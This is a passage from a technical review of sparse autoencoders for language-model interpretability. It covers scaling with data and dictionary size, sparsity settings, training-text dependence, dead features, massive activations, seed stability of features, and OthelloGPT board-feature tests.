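A repeat is worth nearly as much as a new activation while $R$ is far below $R^*$, but repeats add almost nothing once $R$ is far above it, and the effective count levels off at $U(1+R^*)$. The fitted $R^*$ falls as the dictionary grows, from about 24 for 16k entries to about 8 for 128k. Showing 20 million activations 64 times is worth about 470 million new ones to the 16k dictionary and about 180 million to the 128k one.

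Explained variance (EV) then follows

$$\text{EV} = E_\infty - A\,D^{-\alpha} - B\,N_{\text{eff}}^{-\beta}$$

where $D$ is the number of dictionary entries. $E_\infty$ is a ceiling, the score that an unlimited dictionary with unlimited data would reach. The term with $D$ is the penalty for limited dictionary capacity, and the term with $N_{\text{eff}}$ is the penalty for limited data. The fitted values are $E_\infty = 0.760$, $A = 0.328$, $\alpha = 0.486$, $B = 0.440$ and $\beta = 0.477$, which reproduce the measured scores when $D$ is in thousands and $N_{\text{eff}}$ in millions. The typical error of the fit is 0.005.

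The number of unique activations needed grows roughly in proportion to dictionary size. At 1.28 billion presentations, the 16k dictionary came within 0.005 of its best score with 20 million unique activations, while the 128k dictionary needed 160 million to do the same. A team that trains longer and longer on a small stored sample of model B's activations will see the score flatten, and may mistake the plateau for a limit of the model.

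### Diagnosing the shortage

The table gives the best explained variance that Koriagin and colleagues measured for each dictionary and budget.

| Dictionary | 128M presentations | 640M | 1.28B | Gain from 640M to 1.28B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.6393 | 0.6522 | 0.6530 | 0.0008 |
| 32k | 0.6610 | 0.6803 | 0.6810 | 0.0007 |
| 64k | 0.6648 | 0.6995 | 0.7030 | 0.0035 |
| 128k | 0.6730 | 0.7110 | 0.7197 | 0.0087 |

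Doubling the training barely improves the 16k dictionary, from 0.6522 to 0.6530. Doubling the dictionary size at 1.28 billion presentations raises the score to 0.6810, a gain 35 times as large, so capacity limits the small dictionary. The 128k dictionary still gains 0.0087 from the additional training, and Koriagin and colleagues conclude that its 0.711 at 640 million presentations reflects incomplete training. If a team had found weak results with both SAEs, the remedy would be a larger dictionary for the 16k SAE and more training for the 128k SAE.

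These are single runs without error bars, so the smallest differences in the table mean little by themselves. The diagnosis is based on the pattern that gains are negligible for the two small dictionaries and then rise with size.

A team would not have reached this diagnosis from the fitted law. When all activations are new, the law's data term is the same for every dictionary size, so it predicts a gain of about 0.006 from the additional training at every size. The measured gains were 0.0008 and 0.0087 at the two ends of the size range. A team should therefore compare measured scores and use the law mainly to decide which budgets to try.

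The benefit of a larger dictionary also depends on the number of presentations. Going from 16k to 128k entries raises the score by 0.034 at 128 million presentations and by 0.067 at 1.28 billion. A team that tested larger dictionaries only at the smaller budget would see about half the benefit and might wrongly conclude that model B has little further structure to find.

### How much of the ceiling belongs to the model

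$E_\infty$ depends on the SAE's objective and sparsity, the layer, and how the researchers normalise the activations, so it can't be read simply as the share of a model's activations that consists of clean features. In one result from Koriagin and colleagues, a JumpReLU SAE with only 32k entries reached 0.763 on the same layer of Llama, slightly above the supposed ceiling of 0.760. It had settled at about 100 active entries per token, compared with 32 for the BatchTopK SAEs.

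Scores also vary with the type of text. With 32k entries and 640 million presentations, SAEs of the same kind scored 0.667 on mathematical text, 0.680 on web text and 0.716 on Python code, each tested on held-out text of the type it was trained on.

Some of the limit on SAE performance seems to come from the subject model. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws layer by layer to 844 public SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The benefit of a larger dictionary varied considerably between layers, and the shape of a layer's activations predicted this variation better than its depth did. In the 9B model, a measure of how strongly the activations curve accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in the scaling exponent. Only six layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate an irreducible error, and among those, the layers with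 more curved activations had higher error.

Curvature and dimension rise and fall together in real models, so Zaher and colleagues also built 150 artificial datasets in which they varied the two independently. The number of dimensions along which the data varied mostly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while curvature mostly determined the error left at the largest size. Datasets with no curvature were reconstructed almost perfectly. This is expected because an SAE with few active entries approximates a curved surface with flat pieces. So the irreducible error can come from structure in the model that an SAE is badly suited to describe, and need not be noise, which is what Gao and colleagues had suggested. In the Gemma evidence, however, the public SAEs of different sizes had different training budgets, so some of the variation in their exponents could come from training.

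### Comparing Qwen3-1.7B with Qwen3-8B

Koriagin and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32k entries on layers near the middle of three Qwen3 models, with 1.28 billion presentations each. The best explained variance was 0.796 on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.743 on Qwen3-8B. This difference doesn't show that the larger model is less interpretable, even though the training settings were equal.

The main problem is that equal settings give the larger model less dictionary capacity relative to its size. Activation vectors have 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B and 2,048 in Qwen3-1.7B, so a 32k dictionary has 8 entries per number in the larger model and 16 in the smaller. Gao and colleagues' results also suggest that the larger model should need more entries to reach the same error. On Llama, the fitted capacity penalty for a 32k dictionary is 0.061, which is more than the gap of 0.053 between the two Qwen models.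 The Qwen models could therefore have the same ceiling and differ only in how far a 32k dictionary falls short of it.

More unique activations probably wouldn't close the gap, because the curves for all the Qwen models had flattened. The remaining possible explanations are capacity, sparsity and the models themselves, which can't be separated with only one dictionary size per model. The size of the gap also isn't remarkable, since scores at three layers of Llama alone ranged from 0.681 to 0.713.

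To find out, a team could plot budget curves for both models at no fewer than three or four dictionary sizes, then repeat this with $k$ scaled to the length of the activation vector. If explained variance still levels off lower for the larger model, its activations are harder for this kind of SAE to reconstruct. That wouldn't show that they are harder to interpret, because explained variance gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not anyone can interpret them.

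### Reconstruction settles before the features do

A good reconstruction score also doesn't mean that the SAE's features have stabilized. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four kinds of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, Pythia-160M and Qwen3-8B with 5, 25 or 50 million activations and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was fairly close to the reference with 5 million activations and usually nearly matched it with 25 million.

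They paired each feature with its best counterpart in the reference SAE, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A feature counted as shared if both pairings picked the same counterpart and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7.

| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Shared at 5M | Shared at 25M | Shared at 50M |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |

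In the BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations, both pairings picked the same counterpart for 67% of the features, but hardly any of these pairs were closely aligned. Features matched this loosely can respond to unrelated text. In one pair from the ReLU SAEs, the feature from the small run responded to medical words, especially about cancer, and its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions and code.

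The contrast between the two measures is probably somewhat exaggerated. The reconstruction score is lenient because its baseline is zeroed activations, so an SAE trained on a small budget can still score well. And 100% is not a realistic ceiling for the percentage of shared features, since SAEs that differ only in their seed also disagree on many features. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print have identical positions in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs started from the same initial values. With different seeds, the overlap might have been even lower.

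For replication, the direction of the result matters more than the exact percentages. A team searching model B for a particular feature with an SAE trained on 50 million activations should not stop adding data just because the reconstruction score is near its plateau. A feature found in model A with a small training budget may disappear with a larger one, so the team should first retrain model A's SAE with a larger budget.

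With more training data, a language model could describe the features better in some settings and worse in others. When Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on activations chosen to be as different from each other as possible, descriptions scored better than with randomly chosen activations in 79% of comparisons, but reconstruction got worse. The diverse samples contained unusually large activations, with an average length 29% above normal in the smallest Gemma sample.

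### The number of active entries

Researchers often treat $k$, the number of active entries in an SAE, as a free choice between sparsity and accuracy, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that a wrong value produces wrong features. The two built artificial activations from 50 known directions, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with different values of $k$. With $k = 11$, the SAE learned the true directions. With $k = 5$, every feature was a mixture that included positive amounts of the directions that tended to occur with its own and negative amounts of those that tended not to. With $k = 18$, some features were mixtures and many were correct.

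At 5 active entries, the SAE with mixed features had a lower reconstruction error (2.73) than a dictionary containing exactly the true directions (4.88), so reconstruction error would not have revealed the problem. When too few entries can be active, packing several correlated concepts into each one reduces the error, and training moves away from the correct dictionary. Raising the number of active entries to the right value later in training didn't fully fix the mixed features, but starting too high and lowering it worked fine.

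Nobody knows the true number of active features per token in Gemma-2-2B or Llama-3.2-1B. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used over 100 tasks in which a few SAE features have to predict a label, and performance peaked when the SAE had around 200 active features per token ($k$). Many public SAEs have fewer than 100. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suggest measuring the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which needs no labels and rises when features share components. This similarity rose sharply in both models when $k$ was too low. On Gemma it was nearly flat over a wide range above that, so it is better for ruling out a bad $k$ than for finding the best one.

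A finding can also fail to transfer because the same sparsity setting suits one model better than the other. Suppose model A typically has 60 concepts active on a token and model B has 200. An SAE with $k=64$ could find clean features in A and muddled ones in B, and more data or a larger dictionary might not help.

Simply raising $k$ has a cost, however. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$, using three seeds for each. For features active on 0.5% to 5% of tokens, which they call rare, the average share that stayed active was:

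| Setting varied | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active entries: 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary entries: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Changing $k$ had a large effect, while changing dictionary size had almost none. Researchers usually increase both together, which makes the decline look like an effect of large dictionaries. Reconstruction still improved as $k$ rose, with the error falling from 1.35 to 0.89 for the largest dictionary.

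Huang and colleagues trace the loss to the way TopK selects features. A feature is active only if it ranks among the top $k$. When $k$ is high, many features near the cutoff have nearly the same score, so a change of wording is enough to reorder them. The last selected feature and the first rejected one were less than 0.01 apart on 10% of inputs when $k$ was 32 and on 54% when $k$ was 128. Under paraphrase, features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94% of the time, and those furthest from it 0.6% of the time.

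Each SAE has its own set of rare features, so part of the decline could come from comparing different features. An entry that counts as rare at $k=32$ may be common at $k=128$. The training runs were also short, at 10 million tokens, but longer training doesn't look like an easy remedy. In the smallest setting, rare features stayed active 80% of the time after 200,000 tokens and 65% after 10 million.

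The two studies support opposite choices of $k$, but they don't contradict each other, because they used different models and different criteria for judging features. A team therefore can't settle the choice by copying the value of $k$ that worked on model A. It has to try several values on both models and score them on the property that the original finding relied on. For example, if the finding was that a feature detects flattery regardless of the user's phrasing, the team has to measure how stable the feature is under paraphrase.

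### The choice of training text

An SAE with enough entries, enough data and a sensible $k$ can still miss a concept because the training text rarely contains it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, looked for refusal in Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat. Refusal is a convenient positive control because they already knew it was there. Earlier researchers had identified a refusal direction by taking the mean activation just before the reply to harmful instructions and subtracting the same mean for harmless ones.

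Two SAEs were trained on the same layer with identical settings, each with 32,768 dictionary entries and 400 million training tokens. One used the Pile, which is mostly web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of chatbot conversations. Both datasets were put in the model's chat format. On conversations, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance and the Pile SAE explained 75%, a fairly small gap.

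For refusal, the gap was much larger. A single feature from the chat SAE approximated the refusal direction better than a combination of 32 features from the Pile SAE. The Pile SAE's closest feature seemed to respond to harmful subject matter in general, activating on words such as "bomb", while the chat SAE had a feature that activated at the end of harmful requests. Removing this chat feature's direction made the model comply with more of 100 harmful instructions than removing the Pile feature's direction did, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself. If the team had trained only the Pile SAE and hadn't known about the refusal direction, they might have reported that this model has no clean representation of refusal.

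Kissane and colleagues also trained an SAE with each dataset on the base model, the version from before chat training, and tested all four SAEs on the chat model's refusal direction. The SAE trained on the base model with chat data recovered the direction better than the one trained on the chat model with the Pile. In this case, the choice of text mattered more than which model supplied the activations. The evidence is limited to one SAE per combination and one small model, whose base and chat versions are closely related.

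The result fits Peng and colleagues' account, in which an SAE learns the concepts most common in its training text. Refusal can therefore be common enough in chat data for an SAE to learn it, but too rare in web text. They also compared SAEs trained on five text collections, some of which overlapped, and found that between 26% and 59% of the directions in one SAE had a match in another. Many directions therefore recur when the training text changes, but a particular feature may not.

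A much larger dictionary may make the choice of text less important, because it has room for less common features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million entries, 64 times as many as the SAEs for Qwen1.5. It was trained on 136 billion tokens, 340 times as many, of ordinary pre-training text run through the base model of GPT-4o, and then applied to conversations with fine-tuned versions. A team that looks for the same persona features in a small open model, using a 32k dictionary trained on web text, has changed the dictionary size and training data as well as the subject model.

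## Activation statistics that differ between models and disable the tool

Sometimes an SAE fails on a new model because the model's activations have a mean or variance that the SAE handles badly, and more data, a larger dictionary or a better choice of $k$ won't fix it. In two cases that researchers have studied in detail, a statistic computed from a batch of activations predicts the failure, and a small change to the SAE fixes most of it.

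### A constant offset that leaves features dead

In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou found that SAEs had almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% dead features on AlphaFold3. They traced the difference to a few coordinates of AlphaFold3's activations that are large and nearly constant across inputs.

Before an SAE applies its threshold, it computes a pre-activation for each feature. At the start of training, this is the dot product of the activation vector $x$ with the feature's encoder direction $w_i$. If $\mu$ is the mean activation, the pre-activation splits into two terms:

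$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i\cdot\mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The shift is the same for every input, and only the signal varies. Suppose one coordinate is always near 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A feature with a weight of +0.01 on that coordinate gets about +10 from it on every input, which is much larger than the signal, so the feature is always active. If the weight is −0.01 instead, the feature gets about −10 and is never active.

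The statistic that measures this problem is

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. Encoder directions start as random unit vectors. In $d$ dimensions, the shifts of different features therefore spread around zero with a standard deviation of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$, while one feature's signal varies between inputs with a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C = \Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ of its standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A feature with a shift below $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$ never rises above zero, so ReLU, the function that sets negative values to zero, always silences it. The dimension $d$ cancels, and the expected share of such features is

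$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

In a TopK SAE, a feature must also rank among the $k$ largest of $n$ on at least one input. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts determine the ranking and it hardly changes between inputs. The bar is then the shift that only a share $k/n$ of the features exceed, which gives

$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k=\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

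AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15. With 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26 and $C/\gamma$ is 0.284, so the first formula gives $\Phi(-0.284) \approx 0.39$ as the share of features that are never positive. With $k=64$ and $n=8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42, and the second formula gives $\Phi(2.136) \approx 0.98$ as the share that never rank in the top $k$. The 98% includes the 39%, because a feature that is never positive can't rank in the top $k$. Only about 130 of the 8,192 features would ever be active. The measured share of inactive features at the start of training was 99%. On the GPT-2 layer, where $\gamma$ is below 1, the first formula gives practically zero.

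Simon and colleagues tested the formulas on 454 layers from 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the share of dead features at the start of training was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. The formulas assume normally distributed signals. In some layers of the protein model ESM3, rare inputs produced signals twice as large as that assumption allows, and 5% to 15% fewer features were dead than predicted.

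Tokens with very long activation vectors inflate $\sigma$ and hide the offset, so Simon and colleagues normalise each token before measuring $\gamma$. Without that step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B had the wrong sign (−0.61).

### Why more training barely helps, and what does

Dead features receive no gradient on their encoder weights. A feature that is positive but ranks too low can still recover, because the active features shrink during training, which moves it up the ranking. A feature that is always negative recovers only if the SAE's bias, a learned vector the encoder subtracts from every input, grows to match the offset.

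The bias can take longer to reach the mean than a practical training run lasts. On artificial activations with $\gamma$ at 5 or less, it reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or more, it had covered only 50% to 70% of the distance after two million steps, and 75% to 90% of the features were still dead. The encoder multiplies its weights by the large input but only adds the bias, so the active features learn to reproduce the offset first, leaving little error to move the bias. On AlphaFold3, the bias had covered less than 0.3% of the offset after 100,000 steps.

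A budget curve on such a model could therefore look flat, and a larger dictionary wouldn't help much. On ESM3, an SAE with 8,192 entries had features for 73 of 187 known biological concepts. With the mean subtracted, an SAE a quarter of that size had features for 100 of them.

This repair, mean-centering, starts the bias at the mean activation, so the shift is zero from the first step. It reduced the share of dead features at the start of training from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost none on ESM3. It changed little on GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\gamma$ is low, which fits the explanation. Some earlier SAE projects centered their activations and others didn't, so two SAEs whose designs share a name can still differ in this respect.

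Even with mean-centering, 73% of SAE features on the genomic model Evo1 were dead at the start of training, and about 58% were dead at the end. Four of Evo1's 4,096 principal directions hold 99% of the variance, and only features aligned with them ever rank in the top $k$. Whitening, which rescales all principal directions to equal variance, eliminated dead features at the start of training. But it also gives directions that barely vary as much weight in the SAE's training as the main ones. High learning rates and strong sparsity penalties can still kill features later in training.

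The ordinary mean can also be the wrong centre. In the language model ModernBERT, a few tokens have such large activations that they pull the mean far from the typical token. Centring on that mean raised the share of dead features in one layer from 55% to 89%. Centring on the geometric median, which a few extreme tokens hardly affect, reduced it to zero.

Dead features were otherwise a small problem for language models in this study. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model they used, though these were small models such as GPT-2 and Pythia-410M.

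### One direction with nearly all the variance

Tokens with extreme activations cause a different failure in language models. A massive activation is an unusually large value in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. According to *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026), massive activations appear as early as the first layer, stay roughly constant through the middle layers and shrink in the last few. The tokens that carry them also act as attention sinks. An attention head's weights must sum to one, so when no earlier token is relevant, most of the weight goes to one of these tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves that if the first token's vector is much longer than the others, a single direction must dominate the activations.

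Massive activations arise from the subject model's own training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three copies of Pythia-410M trained from different seeds. The three coordinates with the largest values were different in every copy, so a tool that masks particular coordinates would fail even on a retrained copy of the same model. In a much smaller model, quadrupling weight decay, a training setting that continually shrinks the weights, roughly halved the peak activation.

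Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how this affects SAEs in ten language models. In the middle layers, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). Their SAEs already subtracted the mean, but that doesn't help because the large values occur at only a few tokens, so they mostly add variance instead of a constant offset. A similar concentration of variance made Reblitz-Richardson's random directions on Qwen nearly identical.

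### What 99.96% explained variance can hide

Let $w_1$ be PC1's share of the variance. Delisle and Tan call everything outside PC1 the content variance. Because the two parts are perpendicular, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is a weighted average:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

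$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}$$

The right-hand side is the dominance factor. On Qwen-2.5-7B, $w_1$ is 0.99888, so the factor is about 890. The SAEs on that model left 0.037% of the total variance unexplained, which is 33% of the content variance (0.037% × 890).

| Subject model | PC1's share of variance | Total variance explained | Content variance unexplained |
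|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

The SAEs for Qwen score best in the table on explained variance, the usual measure, and those for Gemma score worst. However, the Qwen SAEs score worst on content variance. A team that moved from Gemma to Qwen and tracked only explained variance would think its SAEs had improved. *Size Doesn't Matter* found that explained variance similarly masked a difference between two SAE designs. Their overall scores matched, although one failed on the quarter of tokens with the largest activations.

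The name "content" is slightly inaccurate, since the variance outside PC1 can include noise as well as concepts. Qwen's predictions also depend on PC1. When Delisle and Tan replaced Qwen's PC1 value on every token with its average, prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4.

### Why different seeds rebuild the direction differently

Delisle and Tan also ranked each SAE's features by importance, measured by how much the model's prediction loss rises when the feature is set to zero. They counted a feature as shared if a second SAE, trained from another seed, had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. Many SAE features fail this test on any model. But in five of the ten models, including Qwen and GPT-2, 44 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features picked at random.

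The reason is that an SAE can rebuild PC1 in many equally good ways. Suppose it has to produce an amount $a$ along PC1, whose direction is $v$. A single feature pointing along $v$ can do this. So can two features tilted away from $v$ by an angle $\theta$, one to each side:

$$d_\pm = \cos\theta\; v \pm \sin\theta\; u$$

Here $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. If both features have strength $a/(2\cos\theta)$, their components along $u$ cancel and the sum is $a v$. TopK limits the number of active features but not their strength, so all these solutions score the same. There are infinitely many of them because $u$ and $\theta$ can vary. The random initialization determines which one training reaches.

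The same arithmetic explains why such features seem so important. With $\theta$ at 75 degrees, setting both features to zero leaves a squared error of $a^2$. Setting only one to zero leaves $3.7a^2$, because nothing then cancels the other's sideways part. Delisle and Tan tested this on four models by removing only the sideways part of each of the top 50 features, which leaves the reconstruction of PC1 intact. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from setting a feature to zero.

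An L1 penalty favours the single aligned feature, which needs a strength of only $a$, over the two tilted features, whose combined strength is $a/\cos\theta$. When Delisle and Tan added an L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2, the shared portion of the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and content reconstruction changed by less than 1%. Doubling the dictionary size instead left the number of partly aligned features almost unchanged.

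With the penalty, the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300 per SAE, though most of them now matched across seeds. This increase doesn't fit the two-feature picture, in which the penalty should replace the tilted features with one aligned feature.

### Five SAE types on the same models

Delisle and Tan then trained five types of SAE on eight models, using the same activations, dictionary size and training budget for each model. One type not described so far, the Gated SAE, computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. For six of the models, the table gives the percentage of the 50 most important features that recurred with another seed.

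| Subject model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

A team that saw only the TopK column of this crossed comparison would conclude that Gemma has a stable set of important features and that Qwen and GPT-2 don't. The gap between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen is 74.5 percentage points with TopK and zero with ReLU and L1, so the models alone can't explain it. A team that worked only on Gemma would make the opposite mistake and conclude that the type of SAE matters little.

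The number of active features wasn't quite equal (48 to 74 per token), but repeating three of the SAE types with five seeds each gave the same pattern. The Gated results are the least reliable. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the sparsity coefficient from 7 to 8 moved the figure from 15% to 77%. PC1's share of variance isn't a perfect predictor, since it is about the same in Llama as in GPT-2, but Llama's TopK features are much more stable. Delisle and Tan attribute this to Llama's massive activations occurring almost only at the first token, which gives the unstable features less influence on the ranking.

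Some of the instability also comes from the importance measure. Delisle and Tan tried replacing a feature's positive values with other positive values of the same feature, instead of setting the feature to zero. With that measure, 83% of the top 50 features recurred on GPT-2 without any repair, though only 27.5% did on Pythia-1.4B.

### Removing the direction

Delisle and Tan propose a bypass for teams that want to keep TopK. They subtract each activation's PC1 component, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction before the model uses it. On Qwen, the recurring share of the top 50 rose from 6% to 99.5%, the unexplained content variance fell from 33% to 22%, and inserting the SAE into the model did 44% less damage to its predictions. In the other models, content error fell by only 1% to 5%. The two Gemma models had little wrong to begin with and changed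 little.

Another repair is to leave the PC1-aligned features out of the ranking, which needs no retraining. These made up 1% to 4% of the live features. One of Delisle and Tan's tests shows how much this can matter to a replication. They picked five features from the top 50 and edited them to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are".

| Edit | Pythia-1.4B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
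| Original ranking | 0% | 65% |
| PC1-aligned features left out | 32% | 65% |
| PC1-aligned features left out, double strength | 73% | 79% |

A team that saw only the first row would report that the finding on Gemma does not replicate on Pythia. Two changes to the method remove most of the gap between the models. The order of the changes matters, because doubling the edit's strength while keeping the original ranking still never made the edit work on Pythia.

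Even with the bypass, the reconstructions miss between 11% and 28% of the content variance. Across the whole dictionary, 44% to 68% of features recur with another seed, about as many as without it. The bypass made the top features easier for language models to describe on GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, but harder on Llama and Gemma-2-2B. When small sets of features were used to classify text, the bypass changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point on every model.

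### A property of the model and a failure of the pairing

If we blame whichever factor restores the result when changed alone, we would blame both the tool and the model here. Mean-centering makes the SAE work on AlphaFold3, which points to the tool, but the uncentered SAE works well on GPT-2, which points to the model. Changing only the layer can also restore the result. With the same TopK SAEs on Pythia-1.4B, 8% of the top features recurred at layer 12, where the first principal component explains 93% of the variance, and 96% recurred at the final layer, where it explains 11%.

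Both answers are correct. The offset and the dominant direction are properties of the subject model, so a difference in $\gamma$ or $w_1$ is a real difference between two models. The failure, however, depends on both the activations and the SAE design. A careful researcher would therefore report that uncentered TopK SAEs fail on activations with a $\gamma$ of 15, and would give $\gamma$ and $w_1$ for both models.

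A fix that works on one model may not work on another either. Ignoring the first token reduces PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 97% to 4% on GPT-2. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7% because massive activations also occur at later tokens.

Anyone who reuses a public SAE also has to reuse its preprocessing. The developers of Qwen Scope, a collection of SAEs for Qwen models, discarded tokens with extreme activations during training but didn't specify the cutoff. Delisle and Tan ran one of these SAEs on layer 7 of Qwen3-8B with all tokens included, and it left 102% of the variance unexplained, which is worse than always guessing the mean. Without the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activations, the figure was 24%. At layer 18, leaving out such tokens raised the unexplained share from 23% to 33%, because the dominant direction no longer inflated the explained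 share.

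## Tests on models and data whose features are known

Board-game models and artificial activations are useful positive controls for SAEs. In a board game, a short program can compute the facts behind every input, and researchers can build artificial activations from directions they choose. If a tool misses a feature that is certainly present, the feature's absence can't explain the failure. But a tool's success rate on such a test may not hold for a language model, because real activations can have properties that the test lacks.

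### An SAE that found 9 of 180 board features

OthelloGPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters. Its developers trained it to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of random legal moves, without showing it the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) showed in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* that linear probes can still read the state of each square from the model's activations if the labels are relative to the player whose turn it is (empty, mine or yours). Linear probes for black and white do much worse, so a team that tried only those labels could have concluded that the model has no linear representation of the board.

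In early 2024, a post on an AI safety forum described a test of whether an SAE would find the same 192 facts, three for each of the 64 squares, without labels. The test used the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is chance). Linear probes scored above 0.9 on 180 of the facts. The SAE had a feature scoring above 0.9 for only 9 of those 180.

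All nine features detected whether a square was empty. Detecting this is the easy part of the task, because a square stops being empty when someone plays there, whereas its disc can change owner many times. The problem was hard to see from the SAE's usual quality metrics, since only 0.2% of its features were dead and it left 17% of the variance unexplained.

### Rival explanations and reruns

Commenters proposed several explanations. The study's copy of OthelloGPT was trained on 640,000 games, compared with 20 million for the original. Its error rate in predicting legal moves was 5%, compared with 0.01% for the original, so its representations might have been unusually messy. The SAE took its input from layer 6 of 8, where the model may mostly need information about which moves are legal. The dictionary had only 1,024 entries. One commenter also thought that 10 or 100 times as much training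 data would be reasonable.

The L1 penalty could also be responsible. Suppose the model represents discs on two squares along two perpendicular directions, each with strength 1. An SAE with one entry per square needs a total strength of 2 when both discs are present. A single entry for the pair needs only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so the penalty favours it if the pair is common enough. The SAE may therefore learn combinations even though the model has a separate direction for each square.

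Alternatively, the model itself may use combinations of squares. In that case the SAE described the model correctly, and single squares were the wrong thing to look for. One feature in the post activated when five neighbouring squares in one column were all white, which fits either explanation.

The authors' reply to this last objection matters for audits. The probes had shown that a description of the board in human terms could be read from the activations. If an SAE can find many interpretable features and still miss that description, it can also miss a concept that an auditor cares about, whether or not the model treats the concept as a unit.

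Another group had already trained SAEs with various dictionary sizes and L1 penalties on layer 6 of the original OthelloGPT, and described its results as extremely similar. This is evidence against the poorly trained copy of the model being the main cause of the shortfall, although the group gave no figures. The original team then tried earlier layers and stopped forcing the encoder and decoder to share weights. The number of facts with an accurate feature rose from 9 to 33 out of 180, mostly because of the change of layer. The choice of layer therefore explains part of the shortfall, but 147 facts still had no accurate feature.

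Probe accuracy may be a poor guide to which layer to train an SAE on. In *How GPT learns layer by layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) trained another copy of OthelloGPT and looked for SAE features that track whether a disc is safe from being flipped for the rest of the game. They found most of these features in layers 2 to 4, while linear probes for the board kept getting more accurate with depth. The evidence for these features is fairly weak, since they varied between SAE seeds, and Du and colleagues suspect that they may detect edges and corners instead.

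### Coverage and board reconstruction

In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) followed up by training more than 500 SAEs on the original OthelloGPT and as many on a chess model with the same architecture. They scored features by precision, the share of a feature's activations on which a given board property holds, and recall, the share of the property's occurrences on which the feature activates. $F_1$ is the harmonic mean of the two.

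Their coverage metric asks whether each property has a feature of its own. For every property $g$ in a set $G$, it takes the best $F_1$ that any feature $i$ achieves at any activation threshold $t$, and averages:

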